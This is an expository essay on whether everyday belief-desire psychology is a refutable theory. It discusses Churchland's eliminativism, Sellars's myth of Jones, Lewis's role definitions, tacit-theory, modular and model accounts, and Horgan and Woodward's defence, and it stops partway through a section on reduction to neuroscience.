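# Whether Everyday Talk of Beliefs and Desires Is a Theory That Could Be Refuted

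## What everyday mental-state attribution is, and what refuting it would mean

Folk psychology, also called commonsense psychology or belief-desire psychology, is the everyday practice of describing, explaining and predicting people by their beliefs, desires and other mental states. Nearly every adult does this many times a day, mostly without noticing. Much of public life also seems to depend on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) mentions moral, legal, educational and clinical practices. Courts, for example, consider a defendant's state of mind when they ask whether a killing was intentional.

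Philosophers disagree about what everyday mental-state attribution rests on. On a mainstream view in analytic philosophy, people who explain one another's behavior by beliefs and desires are applying a theory of how minds work. Theories can be false, and eliminativism is the view that this one is so badly false that the beliefs, desires and similar states it posits do not exist. Paul Churchland (1981) gave the best-known statement of eliminativism in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*. He expected a completed neuroscience to displace both the principles of commonsense psychology and the things it posits. Few philosophers accept that conclusion, but many accept his premise that commonsense psychology is a theory, so they need to explain where his argument goes wrong.

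### Anna at the door

Anna is looking through the peep-hole in her front door because she thinks someone is knocking. *What is folk psychology?* (Stich and Ravenscroft, 1994) uses this ordinary explanation as an example of folk psychology. It connects behaviour that her flatmate can see with a belief that he cannot. The explanation would still be correct if the noise was only a loose shutter, since Anna went to the door because she thought someone was knocking.

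Stich and Ravenscroft list five abilities that an account of folk psychology should explain. People describe one another in mental terms (Anna thinks someone is knocking, Henry VIII wanted a male heir), and others usually accept the descriptions. They use these descriptions to explain behaviour, for example by saying that Henry divorced Catherine of Aragon because he wanted that heir. They predict in words what others will do, and the success of these predictions is easier to check. Nearly everyone says that a driver approaching a red light will stop, and she nearly always does. People also anticipate behaviour without words. When an umpire throws a star player out of a baseball game, spectators immediately look at the hot-tempered manager, before he has left the dugout. Finally, people recognise generalisations about minds when they hear them, for example that someone at a bar who wants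 a beer, and has no stronger conflicting desire, will typically order one.

All five can occur within a minute at Anna's door. Her flatmate says what Anna thinks and why she is standing there, and predicts that she will open the door if she sees a friend. The visitor outside hears footsteps and straightens his coat without saying anything, even to himself. Both would agree that people who hear knocking usually think someone is at the door.

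These abilities may not all depend on one mechanism, so an account that does well on spoken explanations could do badly on quick, wordless anticipation. The visitor's silent readiness looks a little like a cat's skill at guessing which way a mouse will run, and Stich and Ravenscroft doubt that the cat is telling itself anything. Only the recognition of generalisations openly involves anything like the principles of a theory. Stich and Ravenscroft also admit that the list of abilities is partial and has no natural boundary until someone knows the mechanisms.

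### Attitudes, theories and posits

Anna's thought is a propositional attitude, a mental state directed at a content that one can put in a "that" clause. She thinks *that someone is knocking*. She might instead hope or fear that someone is knocking, and she would then act differently although the content was the same. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* sorts these states by direction of fit. A belief ought to match the world, and it is false if it doesn't. A desire works the other way round, so when the world fails to match it, the desire is unsatisfied rather than false. Explaining an action usually takes one state of each sort. Anna's belief would not have brought her to the peep-hole unless she also wanted to know who was outside, a desire the explanation leaves out because any listener can supply it.

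When the debate began, most philosophers of science thought of a theory as a body of laws, so for such explanations to draw on a theory, they would have to draw on laws. These are general statements of the form "if this, then that" which also cover what would have happened had things been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* gives a typical candidate from common sense: someone who wants X, and believes that the best way to get X is to do Y, will tend to do Y, barring certain conditions. Put "find out who is there" for X and "look through the peep-hole" for Y, and Anna's behaviour follows. The law needs the phrase "barring certain conditions" because Anna might be too frightened to move, or might care more about finishing her bath. Defenders of the theory view answer that the laws of every science above basic physics also have exceptions.

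Hardly anyone could state such a law, so those who think that everybody uses the theory usually call it tacit, meaning that it is a body of information that guides what people do even though they cannot state it. Most people find this idea odd. Anna does not seem to be theorising about her flatmate when she guesses what he wants for supper, and still less about herself when she reports that she thinks someone is knocking. But arguments from Wilfrid Sellars and David Lewis led many philosophers to accept the idea.

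A posit is something that people who hold a theory take to exist because its existence would explain what they observe. Electrons are posits of physics. If folk psychology applies a theory, Anna's belief is also a posit, which her flatmate uses to explain why Anna stoops and puts her eye to the peep-hole. According to common sense, the belief has causes and effects (a noise produced it, and it helped to bring her to the door), and it is about something, namely a person knocking. Eliminativists doubt that science will find anything in Anna with both properties.

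Some philosophers who accept that there is a theory take its posits less literally. Daniel Dennett compared beliefs with centres of gravity, which help people predict how an object will move although nobody could find one by cutting the object open. On that reading, failure to find a distinct belief about knocking in Anna's brain would matter little. Eliminativists target the more literal reading, on which beliefs are inner causes.

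### The argument in four claims

Stich and Ravenscroft complain that eliminativists have not always been clear about what they are arguing, and divide the position into four claims, slightly simplified below.

1. "Belief", "desire" and similar words are theoretical terms of a commonsense theory of the mind.
2. That theory is seriously mistaken: much of what it implies about the causes of behaviour is false.
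3. A mature science of the mind and brain will not refer to beliefs, desires and the rest.
4. Beliefs, desires and the rest do not exist.

These claims do not form a simple sequence in which each leads to the next. Calling the theory mistaken does presuppose that there is a theory, but Stich and Ravenscroft find the remaining connections unclear. Sometimes writers on both sides seem to move straight from the theory's being mistaken to the nonexistence of beliefs. The claim about mature science then follows almost immediately, since scientists should not invoke things that do not exist. At other times they seem to argue that because the theory is mistaken, a mature science will not use it, and that beliefs therefore do not exist. Stich and Ravenscroft report that explicit arguments for that last step are hard to find.

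Showing that a theory is false, or that science doesn't use its categories, doesn't show that the things it describes don't exist. The ancients were badly mistaken about what stars are, but they were still talking about stars. Botanists have no use for the category of weeds, which depends on what gardeners dislike, but weeds still exist. An eliminativist needs a further premise about how wrong a theory has to be, and in what respects, before we can conclude that the things it posits don't exist.

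The claim that everyday talk of beliefs is a theory also needs defence. Critics have objected that such talk is partly a matter of norms, or that its basic function is to warn, promise, congratulate and otherwise manage social life. Eliminativists mostly concede the point and reply that a practice with many uses can still contain a bad causal theory. That reply seems right as far as it goes, since a map hung as decoration can still show a river in the wrong place. But the reply shows only that the theory *could* be false. Churchland argues separately that it *is* false, citing the phenomena it leaves unexplained, its long stagnation and its poor fit with neuroscience.

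If anyone could show that beliefs and desires do not exist, the consequences would be far-reaching. Stich and Ravenscroft ask whether Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation because he wanted to abolish slavery or because he thought it would weaken the Confederacy. If there are no wants or thoughts, neither of the answers that historians argue over can be correct. Therapists could not help anyone by removing irrational beliefs. Jerry Fodor, who defended beliefs and desires in this debate, said that such a result might be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species". These consequences follow if beliefs and desires do not exist, but much less follows if the commonsense theory of them merely contains serious errors.

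### False, nonexistent, or no longer mentioned

"Refuting" folk psychology could therefore mean showing that a theory is false, that the things it posits do not exist, or that people should stop talking about them. Writers often conflate these, and their favorite historical examples make it easier to do so.

Phlogiston is the favourite example. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by saying that burning things give off this substance. Their theory was false, the substance did not exist, and chemists stopped mentioning it except when they told the history of their subject. These three outcomes came together, so they are easy to mistake for one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind*, eliminativists expect beliefs to be rejected just as phlogiston, witches and caloric fluid (a supposed fluid of heat) were.

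Inquisitors blamed witches for local catastrophes. The people they accused were real, but nobody had the powers attributed to witches. To conclude from this that there were no witches, we have to assume that a witch must have those powers, which nobody disputes. The parallel question about beliefs is much harder. Which of the properties that common sense gives to Anna's belief that someone is knocking could a state of her brain lack and still be that belief?

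By contrast, when physicists came to understand light as electromagnetic radiation, they rejected much of what people had thought about it but did not conclude that light doesn't exist.

Churchland cites the daily turning of the heavens as a piece of common sense that was really a theory, and a false one, though it once seemed obvious to anyone who looked up. The sun exists, but it does not travel around a motionless earth each day. Astronomers still say that the sun rises, and they mislead nobody, because the phrase no longer implies the old theory. Someone who expects the commonsense theory of mind to fail could hope that people will likewise be able to keep saying "Anna thinks someone is knocking" without implying that theory.

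Irvine and Sprevak (2018) sharpen the distinction in *Eliminativism about consciousness*. An *entity* eliminativist holds that something does not exist, while a *discourse* eliminativist holds that serious science should stop talking in terms of it. Neither position implies the other. The physicist Ernst Mach denied that atoms exist but still wanted physicists to talk about them, because doing so helped them make predictions. Conversely, weeds exist, but botanists do better not to use the term.

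Irvine and Sprevak add that discourse eliminativists must show that some alternative vocabulary serves the aims of science better on balance. Scientists seldom give up a vocabulary, however poor, until they have a better one. The eliminativists' proposal covers only serious science and leaves open how people should talk in stories, jokes or everyday conversation.

These possibilities have very different implications for Anna. If the commonsense theory is false but beliefs exist, she does think that someone is knocking, and people are wrong only about what thinking is or how it gets her to the door. If there are no beliefs, the explanation is false in the same way as "a demon drove her to the door". If psychologists have good reason to drop the word "belief", that alone has no bearing on whether her flatmate should go on using it.

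### Three accounts of how her flatmate knows

Theory-theory holds that people understand minds by applying a theory of how mental states cause behaviour. On this view, the flatmate sees Anna's stance at the peep-hole and infers that she has the belief that would best explain it. He reasons roughly like a doctor who infers an infection from a rash, except that most of his reasoning is tacit.

Simulation theorists think that he runs his own thinking and deciding on pretend inputs. He imagines hearing a knock, finds himself inclined to look, and attributes to Anna the belief he would have had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* notes that a person who can use his own mind as a model does not need to store general information about what makes people act.

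According to Daniel Hutto's account in *The Narrative Practice Hypothesis*, the flatmate makes sense of Anna by finding the reason for which she acted, and finds it by fitting her into a small story about a person with a belief and a desire. Hutto holds that children acquire this skill through guided exposure to stories about people who act for reasons, from which they learn the basic structure of such explanations and the norms for using them.

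The choice matters to eliminativism, which starts from the claim that everyday mental-state attribution uses a theory. If the flatmate uses no theory, it seems that he cannot be using a false one, and the argument fails before any evidence from neuroscience is considered. Several philosophers drew that conclusion when simulation theory appeared in the 1980s. Stich and Ravenscroft think they drew it too quickly, because however the flatmate arrives at his view of Anna, he will still agree to generalisations about what people think and want, and those could be false.

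## The view that people apply a theory of mind

Adam Morton coined the name "theory-theory" in 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted to emphasise that the claim "folk psychology is a theory" is itself a theory, and not obviously true. Anna and her flatmate would probably doubt the claim too, because they are not aware of doing any theorising.

Morton, in *Folk Psychology*, explains what attracted philosophers to the idea in the 1970s. It offered to solve the old puzzle of how anyone can know that other people have minds. The traditional answer, which few philosophers still found convincing, was that each of us reasons by analogy from our own case. If the flatmate has a theory, he can believe that Anna has a mind because that best explains what he observes. The idea also fitted functionalism, then the leading account of the mind, which defines mental states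 by how they interact. A theory that everyone shares could specify those interactions. Finally, it gave philosophers more sensible questions to ask. Hardly anyone can seriously doubt that other people have minds, but it is easy to imagine that the commonsense theory of minds is only roughly true, or that experiments will lead to a better one.

### Sellars's story about Jones

The idea comes mainly from a fictional story that Wilfrid Sellars told in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) to attack the traditional view that people cannot be wrong about what they are currently thinking. If that view were right, eliminativism would fail immediately. When Anna sincerely said that she believed someone was knocking, her sincerity would guarantee that she did believe it, so at least one belief would exist.

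Sellars imagines ancestors whose language describes only public objects and public behaviour. He calls it a Rylean language, after Gilbert Ryle, who analysed talk about the mind as talk about behaviour. These people can describe what someone does and what she would do in other circumstances, but they have no words for thoughts. They can also say what a sentence means and whether it is true. Sellars gives them this ability because thoughts are about things, and people who can already say that a sentence is about rain have the idea they will need to say that a thought is about rain.

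Then a genius called Jones appears. He notices that people behave as intelligently when they are silent as when they talk their plans through aloud. One hungry man says "Here is something to eat" and eats it, while another eats without a word. Jones proposes that something like speech goes on inside both men and is the true cause of their eating. Spoken words, when there are any, are only its last stage. These inner episodes have meaning, as speech does, but they involve no hidden tongue and no sound. Jones has no view about what they consist of. Sellars compares them to the molecules in a gas, which scientists had good reason to believe in before anyone could observe them, and he allows that thoughts may turn out to be events in the brain.

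In the last stage Jones teaches his theory to everyone else. At first they apply it to themselves in the same way as to others, so Dick watches his own behaviour and concludes that he must be thinking that it will rain. Jones then trains him by applauding when Dick says "I am thinking that it will rain" and his behaviour supports the statement, and frowning when it doesn't. Eventually Dick can give fairly reliable reports of his thoughts without watching himself. A language that began as pure theory has, in Sellars's words, "gained a reporting role".

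Nobody supposes that any of this happened. In *Revisiting the Myth of Jones*, Tripodi restates the story as a conditional: if people with a certain language learned this theory and went through this training, they would acquire the concept of a thought. This can be true even if nobody ever met the condition. By the end of the story, Dick reports his thoughts as we do, immediately and without evidence, and other people usually believe him. Yet his words got their meaning from a theory about the causes of behaviour. So the ease with which Anna reports her thoughts doesn't prove that her words are free of theory.

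Stich and Ravenscroft distinguish two ways Dick could be wrong. His training may occasionally fail, so that he reports a thought he isn't having. More seriously, Jones may have been wrong from the start. If the best explanation of silent intelligence involves nothing like inner speech, then every report anyone has ever made in Jones's vocabulary is false, however fluent and sincere. Eliminativists drew this more radical lesson from the story, but Sellars did not stress it. He even thought it would be "most misleading" to call the concept of a thought a theoretical concept, given its use in reports.

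The story removes an objection to theory-theory but gives little positive reason to accept the theory. Other histories could have led to the same fluent talk. If our ancestors had learned to say "I think it will rain" as a cautious way of saying "It will rain", without any hypothesis about inner causes, they would have sounded much like Dick.

### Defining belief by its role

The story lacks an exact account of how a theory could give words like "belief" their meaning, and David Lewis supplied one. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) presents the general method, and *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972) applies it to the mind.

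His example is a detective who tells everyone gathered in the drawing room of a country house that X, Y and Z murdered Mr Body. According to the detective, X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a bomb in the attic, and X handed Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. Nobody has heard of X, Y or Z, and the detective never explains the names, but the listeners understand them perfectly well. X is whoever did what X does in the story. If Plum turns out to have done those things, X is Plum. This identification follows from what the detective told the listeners and what they have found out about Plum, so they don't adopt it because it makes for a simpler theory. If nobody did anything like what the detective described, the names refer to no one.

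Lewis suggests treating "belief", "desire" and "pain" like the detective's names. The story that introduces them consists of platitudes, generalisations about mental states that nearly everyone accepts and knows others accept. Most describe how mental states, together with what people perceive, cause other mental states and behaviour. Others only classify mental states, for example toothache as a kind of pain.

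Three platitudes about people like Anna are enough to illustrate the method. Let *b* be the belief that someone is at the door, and *d* the desire to find out who it is.

1. A knock tends to cause *b*.
2. News of burglaries in the street tends to cause *d*.
3. *b* and *d* together tend to cause a person to look through the peep-hole.

Write T[*b*, *d*] for the single long sentence that joins all three with "and". Everyone already understands "knock", "burglaries", "cause" and "peep-hole", so only *b* and *d* need defining. The next step is to replace them with variables:

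T[*x*, *y*] = a knock tends to cause *x*, news of burglaries in the street tends to cause *y*, and *x* and *y* together tend to cause a person to look through the peep-hole.

No mental word remains. Putting "there are an *x* and a *y* such that" at the front gives what philosophers call the Ramsey sentence of the theory, after Frank Ramsey:

∃*x* ∃*y* T[*x*, *y*]

This is the bare claim that something or other fills the two roles. Lewis's definition then reserves the two names for whatever fills them:

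(*b*, *d*) = the (*x*, *y*) such that T[*x*, *y*]

For a theory with any number of new terms, let **t** be the list of terms and **x** the matching list of variables. The definition is then **t** = the **x** such that T[**x**]. Lewis defines the belief and the desire together, in words that were already understood, so the definition is not circular even though it picks out each partly by its relation to the other. He also treats believing as one state that relates people to propositions. A single platitude can therefore cover whatever anyone believes, and a serious version of the theory would not need separate platitudes about doors.

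Suppose neuroscientists find that knocks put Anna's brain into state N1, that news of burglaries puts it into state N2, that N1 and N2 together make her go to the peep-hole, and that no other pair of states fits the description. It follows that her belief is N1 and her desire is N2. Lewis expected discoveries of this kind.

Suppose instead they find that a knock triggers a state that is enough on its own to send Anna to the peep-hole, and that news of burglaries produces no lasting state. Then nothing fills the role of *y*, so no pair of states satisfies T. This means that *b* names nothing either, even though a knock still causes something in Anna that makes her look. In Lewis's phrase, the mental terms "stand or fall together". Eliminativists can use this to say precisely what it would be for there to be no beliefs.

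Because the definition uses the word "the", Lewis also counts a theory as false if more than one set of things fits it. The toy theory almost certainly fails this test. A knock causes an event in Anna's ear, then others along her auditory nerve and in her brain, and each of these, given her desire, tends to make her look. Any of them could be *x*. Adding platitudes would help. For example, people also come to believe that someone is at the door when they see a shadow beneath it, which rules out events in the ear. But *How to Define Theoretical Terms* points out that strengthening a theory makes it less likely to fit several sets of things and more likely to fit none, in which case it is also false. Lewis reduces this risk by requiring only that most of the platitudes hold, and by letting a term name whatever comes near enough to filling its role.

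Lewis agrees that no prehistoric genius introduced the word "belief". He calls Sellars's story a good myth, meaning that our mental words mean just what they would mean if the story were true. He admits that he has not tested this. The only evidence he offers is that the platitudes seem almost true by definition. If someone described beliefs that nothing caused and that never affected what anyone did, we would wonder whether he was talking about beliefs at all. According to Lewis, the myth explains this impression and also why so many philosophers found behaviourism plausible.

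Lewis's account also deals with a common complaint about theory-theory, that ordinary explanations cite no laws. The flatmate says only that Anna thinks someone is knocking and wants to know who it is. If Lewis is right, those statements imply laws. They can be true only if Anna has states that fill the roles of belief and desire, and a state fills such a role only if it is connected to behaviour in a lawlike way.

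A weaker part of the account is Lewis's confidence about what the platitudes are. That depends on what ordinary people accept, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Lewis's own intuitions are a poor guide to this. He assumes that common sense characterises mental states by their causes and effects, which is also the theory of mind he defends as a philosopher.

Dewhurst, in *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies*, objects more broadly to Lewis's picture of everyday talk as an early attempt at science, which Fodor and Churchland both inherited despite their disagreement. Dewhurst thinks that people like the flatmate are interpreting what a whole person does, and have no views about the mechanisms inside her. If the third platitude in the toy theory means only that people who have heard a knock and are worried about burglars usually look, no discovery about the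 brain could count much against it. It becomes a risky claim when "cause" refers to two separate states inside Anna that jointly move her. Lewis needs the risky reading to define *b* and *d*, but he gives little evidence that ordinary speakers intend it.

### A theory that nobody can state

Jones could explain his theory to his neighbours, but nobody today seems able to do the same. Morton reports an overwhelming consensus among philosophers and psychologists that adults teach children no explicit theory of mind. The main reason is that nobody can state such a theory in enough detail. For example, everyone judges when a stronger motive will override a weaker one, but nobody can write down the rule for doing so.

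Jerry Fodor had already suggested an answer in a 1968 paper about tacit knowledge, which Stich and Ravenscroft quote at length. Using the example of tying one's shoes, Fodor imagines a little man in the head who keeps a library. When you decide to tie your shoes, the man takes down the volume on shoe-tying, reads the first instruction, and presses a button that makes your left hand take hold of the lace. He continues this way until he reaches the word "end".

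As it stands, this explains very little, because the little man has to be about as clever as the person whose behaviour he explains. Fodor therefore gives him subordinates with simpler jobs. One is in charge of grasping shoelaces and has assistants who look for the lace or bend the fingers. The jobs become simpler at each level until the nervous system can do them without instructions. At that point no little men are left, only a structured body of information and some basic operations that use it. A person can tie their shoes without knowing what is in the book, and many people would struggle to explain over the telephone how to tie a bow.

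Linguistics made this proposal more respectable. Speakers can tell immediately that a sentence is ungrammatical. If Noam Chomsky is even roughly right, they do so using principles that most of them could not understand without a course in linguistics. A tacit theory of mind would work similarly, so the flatmate's inability to state its laws would not be evidence that he lacks one.

Stich and Ravenscroft give two reasons for thinking that the stored principles would differ from the platitudes that people recognise. First, there are far too many platitudes for people to have stored each one separately. Most people would agree that someone who believes all scorpions are poisonous, and who learns that Henry's pet is a scorpion, will typically conclude that Henry's pet is poisonous. They would agree just as readily if the example were about spiders or Henry's sister's pet, so they presumably derive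 such cases from something more abstract. Second, the platitudes people can recognise, however numerous, probably leave out much of the information needed to predict behaviour as well as people do.

The appeal to tacit knowledge therefore answers the objection, but it makes the theory much harder to examine. We can no longer find out what the theory contains, or perhaps even whether there is a theory in the usual sense, by asking people what they believe about minds. Stich and Ravenscroft imagine that the little man might use two books, one with general statements about minds and another with instructions for applying them. The statements could be false. But he might manage with instructions alone, and an instruction such as "cross the left lace over the right" can be good or bad advice without being true or false.

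### Built in, worked out, or modelled

Theory-theorists disagree about where the tacit theory comes from and what form it takes. The answers affect whether people could ever replace the theory with a better one.

Many hold that the theory belongs to a mental module, a specialised mechanism that deals with one subject and has no access to most of what the person knows. In vision, for example, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines can make the lines look unequal, even to someone who has measured them. If a module produces the flatmate's judgements about Anna, learning neuroscience might have just as little effect on them.

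Fodor and the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen think that this module is innate. Their view is supported by the fact that people in every culture seem to interpret one another in terms of mental states, and that children begin early, without lessons. Peter Carruthers also traces folk psychology to an innate theory in *Explaining Our Actions* (2025), although he argues that the standard model of belief and desire deals badly with habits, fast skilled movements and much emotional behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Carruthers assumes a small group of English-speaking philosophers have correctly described the core of the theory, yet if all humans are born with it, it is puzzling that nobody else has managed to describe it. The puzzle is less serious if the theory is tacit, since people can use a grammar all their lives without being able to write it down, but it is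 still a reason to doubt that the philosophers' version is accurate.

Others, including Cecilia Heyes, think that children acquire the module from their culture, much as they acquire the ability to read. Writing is too recent for humans to have evolved a mechanism for reading, yet literate adults can hardly look at a word without reading it. On this view, the theory might differ between cultures, and Lewis's platitudes might not be common to the whole species. The theory could also change over generations if people brought up their children differently, even if each adult found it very hard to revise.

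In 1992, Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman proposed a more flexible view. They argued that children construct their theory of mind as scientists construct theories, by collecting evidence, experimenting and giving up ideas that fail. Children start with a simple theory, typically add the idea of a false belief at around four, and keep making smaller changes into early adulthood. Gopnik later preferred to describe scientists as big children. This version is the most promising for eliminativists, because people who have already revised their theory of mind in response to evidence could presumably do so again.

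The view that people apply a theory of mind has trouble explaining why everyone ends up with the same theory. Scientists who work separately from different evidence often disagree, and children grow up in very different households. Barker, in *Computer Modeling and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, considers this a serious problem, though he credits Gopnik with confronting it. The psychologist Alan Leslie (2000) raises another objection. Children do form opinions about what makes beliefs false, just as people form opinions about ghosts, but Leslie argues that they must have the concept of belief before they can form a theory about it. If he is right, this is also a problem for Lewis, who held that words like "belief" get their meaning from the theory.

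The remaining version replaces laws with a model. *Model Theory*, a post on a philosophy blog, credits the original proposal to Heidi Maibom, who published it in 2003. Godfrey-Smith (2005) developed a slightly different version in *Folk Psychology as a Model*, drawing on his work on how scientists use models.

Physicists often describe a pendulum that hangs from a weightless string and meets no air resistance, though they know no such pendulum exists. The model is very good for working out how long a grandfather clock's pendulum takes to swing, but useless for working out how soon it will stop if nobody winds the clock. It would be odd to ask whether the imaginary pendulum is true, because it is an object for comparison. What can be true or false is a claim someone makes using the model, such as that the clock's pendulum takes about as long to swing as the imaginary one.

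Anna's flatmate might use a model of an agent in much the same way. The model has some beliefs, some desires and a way of combining them into action, and he fills in the details to suit Anna. If she seems unsure what she heard, he can let the belief come in degrees. Maibom thinks this flexibility helps to explain how people make adjustments for particular cases, which a fixed set of laws would not specify. The flatmate can also use the model without deciding how literally to take its parts, such as whether anything in Anna's brain corresponds to the belief, just as a physicist can use the frictionless pendulum without deciding what the string is made of.

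In the abstract of *Folk Psychology as a Model*, Godfrey-Smith says that treating folk psychology as a model dissolves the 1980s debate about eliminativism. Both sides assumed that folk psychology includes definite commitments about what is in the head, which neuroscience would confirm or refute. If it is a model, it has no such commitments of its own. Even so, people make definite claims when they use it. A jury that finds that a defendant intended to kill means that he really did intend it, not just that it is useful to picture him that way. Eliminativists can still dispute such claims, even if they can't refute the model itself.

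The view may also be hard to tell apart from its rivals. *The Rise of Simulation Theory*, another blog post, argues that Godfrey-Smith failed to define a stable position, because the models he contrasts with theories seem as if they could be simulations. He might accept part of this, since he expects theory-like and simulation-like elements to combine naturally. Marc Slors warns that because psychologists can use a model of beliefs and desires to describe almost any smooth interaction between people, they may wrongly conclude that the people themselves were using one.

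### A false theory that people could not give up

Most of the debate has assumed that folk psychology will either prove broadly correct and survive or prove badly wrong and disappear. Churchland predicted that a framework based on neuroscience would gradually spread to the public and become a new folk psychology. Fodor thought our present folk psychology was innate and that science would vindicate it. Barker calls these positions optimistic eliminativism and optimistic preservationism. In 2002 he described another possibility, pessimistic preservationism, on which folk psychology is radically wrong but built into our brains, so nothing will ever displace it.

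Barker reaches this conclusion by accepting Fodor's view that the theory is innate and asking why anyone should expect an innate theory to be true. Natural selection favours whatever works. As Barker puts it, Mother Nature has a poor record as a theorist, and his main example is intuitive physics. Most people feel that a thing keeps moving only while something pushes it. A heavy box pushed across the floor stops when the pushing stops, which seems to confirm this. Galileo and Newton showed that only a *change* of motion requires a force, and that the box stops because of friction. Schools have taught this for centuries, yet psychologists find that people still use the old principle to make predictions and that it makes the new one harder to learn.

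Barker argues that folk psychology is even more likely to be wrong than intuitive physics. The forces and objects of intuitive physics closely resemble things that people can see and feel, whereas beliefs and desires are connected with observation only indirectly. Behaviourists tried for decades to define such states in terms of observable behaviour and failed. Many of folk psychology's principles also apply only to creatures with language. Our distant ancestors had none, so natural selection could not have tested those principles on them.

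This gives some reason to worry about an innate theory, but it is not evidence that the theory is false. Barker concedes that intuitive physics may not be innate, which weakens the comparison. His point about selection is stronger. Selection can favor accurate predictions of what other people will do even when the theory behind them is badly mistaken, as with the idea that the sun goes round the earth. He hopes to avoid the pessimistic conclusion by arguing that people simulate one another rather than use a theory.

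The physics example also shows that "could not give up" is ambiguous, since it can mean being unable to reject a theory or being unable to stop using it. Physicists have rejected the principle that motion requires force, even if some of them still find it intuitive when they push a box. If Barker's fear is justified, people might likewise reject the commonsense theory of mind in their science while continuing to use it everywhere else. Anna's flatmate could take a degree in some future neuroscience that makes no use of beliefs and still think, when he sees her at the peep-hole, that she thinks someone is knocking.

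## The case that the theory is false, and its defenders

Even if Anna's flatmate applies a theory when he says that she thinks someone is knocking, it may be a good theory. Churchland argued in 1981 that it is not, because it has explanatory gaps, has long stagnated and fits poorly with neuroscience. He admitted that ordinary people explain and predict one another's behaviour remarkably well, and that this looks like an excellent reason to trust the theory, but he thought its failings outweigh this reason. He concluded only that philosophers should take the possibility of eliminating the theory very seriously.

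Horgan and Woodward (1985), in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, answered all three points. They claimed that the principles of common sense are mostly correct, and that people often do have the beliefs and desires that others attribute to them. The second claim needs its own defence because the principles could be true even if nobody had ever believed or wanted anything, just as it is true that all unicorns have horns even though there are no unicorns. They also rejected the view, which they attributed to Dennett, that beliefs are useful fictions. A fiction cannot cause anything, and they wanted to keep the idea that Anna's belief helped to bring her to the door.

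### What the theory leaves unexplained

Churchland lists many phenomena that common sense barely explains, including mental illness, creative imagination, differences in intelligence, and why people spend a third of their lives asleep. It does not explain how people see in three dimensions when the images in their eyes are flat, or how they so quickly remember what is relevant. A fielder can say that she ran towards the fence because she wanted to catch the ball and believed it would land there, but she cannot say how she worked out where it would land.

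Churchland thought learning was the hardest case. People ordinarily think of learning as acquiring and storing beliefs. But a child has to learn how to form and store beliefs, so the ordinary account cannot explain how learning starts. Fodor avoided this problem by holding that thought has the structure of a language from birth, even in animals, but Churchland rejected this view.

He thought these gaps show that the theory is superficial but do not prove it false. He also thought they make it easier to suspect that the theory works only because people apply it selectively and force awkward behaviour to fit.

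Horgan and Woodward replied that nobody can know in advance what a theory ought to cover. Critics once expected theories of light to explain facts that belong to the physiology of the eye, and this slowed progress in optics. Others complained that Lavoisier's chemistry dealt with how substances form compounds but did not explain why metals are shiny. Likewise, a theory that people use to explain actions may not need to explain sleep. Horgan and Woodward added that psychologists have developed detailed theories of perception, memory and learning using concepts much like belief and desire, so these concepts have been more productive than Churchland allowed.

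The reply works better for sleep than for learning. Nobody expects an explanation of why Anna went to the door to cover why she dreams. But beliefs are central to the theory, and people acquire most of them by learning, so a theory that cannot explain learning leaves out something important about beliefs. Still, this omission doesn't show that the theory is false. Darwin was right about natural selection even though he had no correct account of inheritance, on which it depends.

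### Twenty-five centuries without progress

According to Churchland, the history of folk psychology is one of retreat followed by stagnation. People once explained the wind's behaviour by its anger and the moon's by its jealousy, and they made sacrifices to placate the gods. Over the past two or three thousand years, they have restricted the literal use of such explanations to humans and the higher animals. Even there, he thought, we explain behaviour hardly any better than Sophocles did. Using a term from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, he called folk psychology a degenerating research programme, meaning that it has stopped producing new successes despite many unsolved problems.

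Horgan and Woodward doubted that everyday explanations of behaviour had stayed the same. They suggested that Europeans of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries usually explained behaviour by fixed traits of character, whereas people in the twentieth century often pointed to the situation someone was in. They invited readers to compare Jane Austen's novels with John Barth's. People have also become more willing to explain actions by unconscious beliefs and motives. Horgan and Woodward thought the shift towards situations was an improvement, because psychologists had found that situations predict behaviour better than people used to suppose.

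These examples, which they offered tentatively, show fairly superficial changes to the theory. Someone who explains a theft by an unconscious wish has found a new sort of wish, but she still assumes that people do what they think will get them what they want. Churchland could say that this central principle has not changed since Sophocles. But the retreat he describes counts partly against him, because when people stopped attributing anger to the wind, they corrected their view of where the theory applies, which is a kind of progress.

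Horgan and Woodward had a better reply. They argued that lack of progress is poor evidence that a theory like folk psychology is false. Most people who use folk psychology are not trying to discover new laws. Like detectives and historians, they apply generalisations they already have to particular cases. People have also believed for thousands of years that a rock can shatter a pot and that a camel will die without water, and nobody treats the lack of progress in these beliefs as a reason to doubt them.

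The pot and the camel also help answer a related argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Churchland. The argument is that common sense is unlikely to have got the mind right, because folk physics, folk biology and folk ideas about disease all proved badly mistaken, and the mind is harder to understand than any of their subjects. But the record is mixed, since folk physics includes the truth about rocks and pots as well as the falsehood that motion requires force. Common sense has been least reliable about hidden causes, so there is still reason to worry about beliefs if they are hidden causes.

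### Whether beliefs must fit into neuroscience

Churchland thought folk psychology does worst when we compare it with the rest of science. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary theory and neuroscience are growing into a single account of what humans are and how they behave, and he saw no place in it for beliefs and desires. To him, folk psychology looked the way alchemy must have looked when chemistry was taking shape.

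A reduction would have reassured him. Physicists reduced the temperature of a gas to the average kinetic energy of its molecules by matching a term in the old theory with an expression in the new one. The old laws then followed, at least roughly, from the new. Horgan and Woodward agreed that nobody is likely to do this for belief. People had the concept long before they knew about neurons. And if Martians made of quite different stuff could have beliefs, no description of human brain chemistry would cover every believer.

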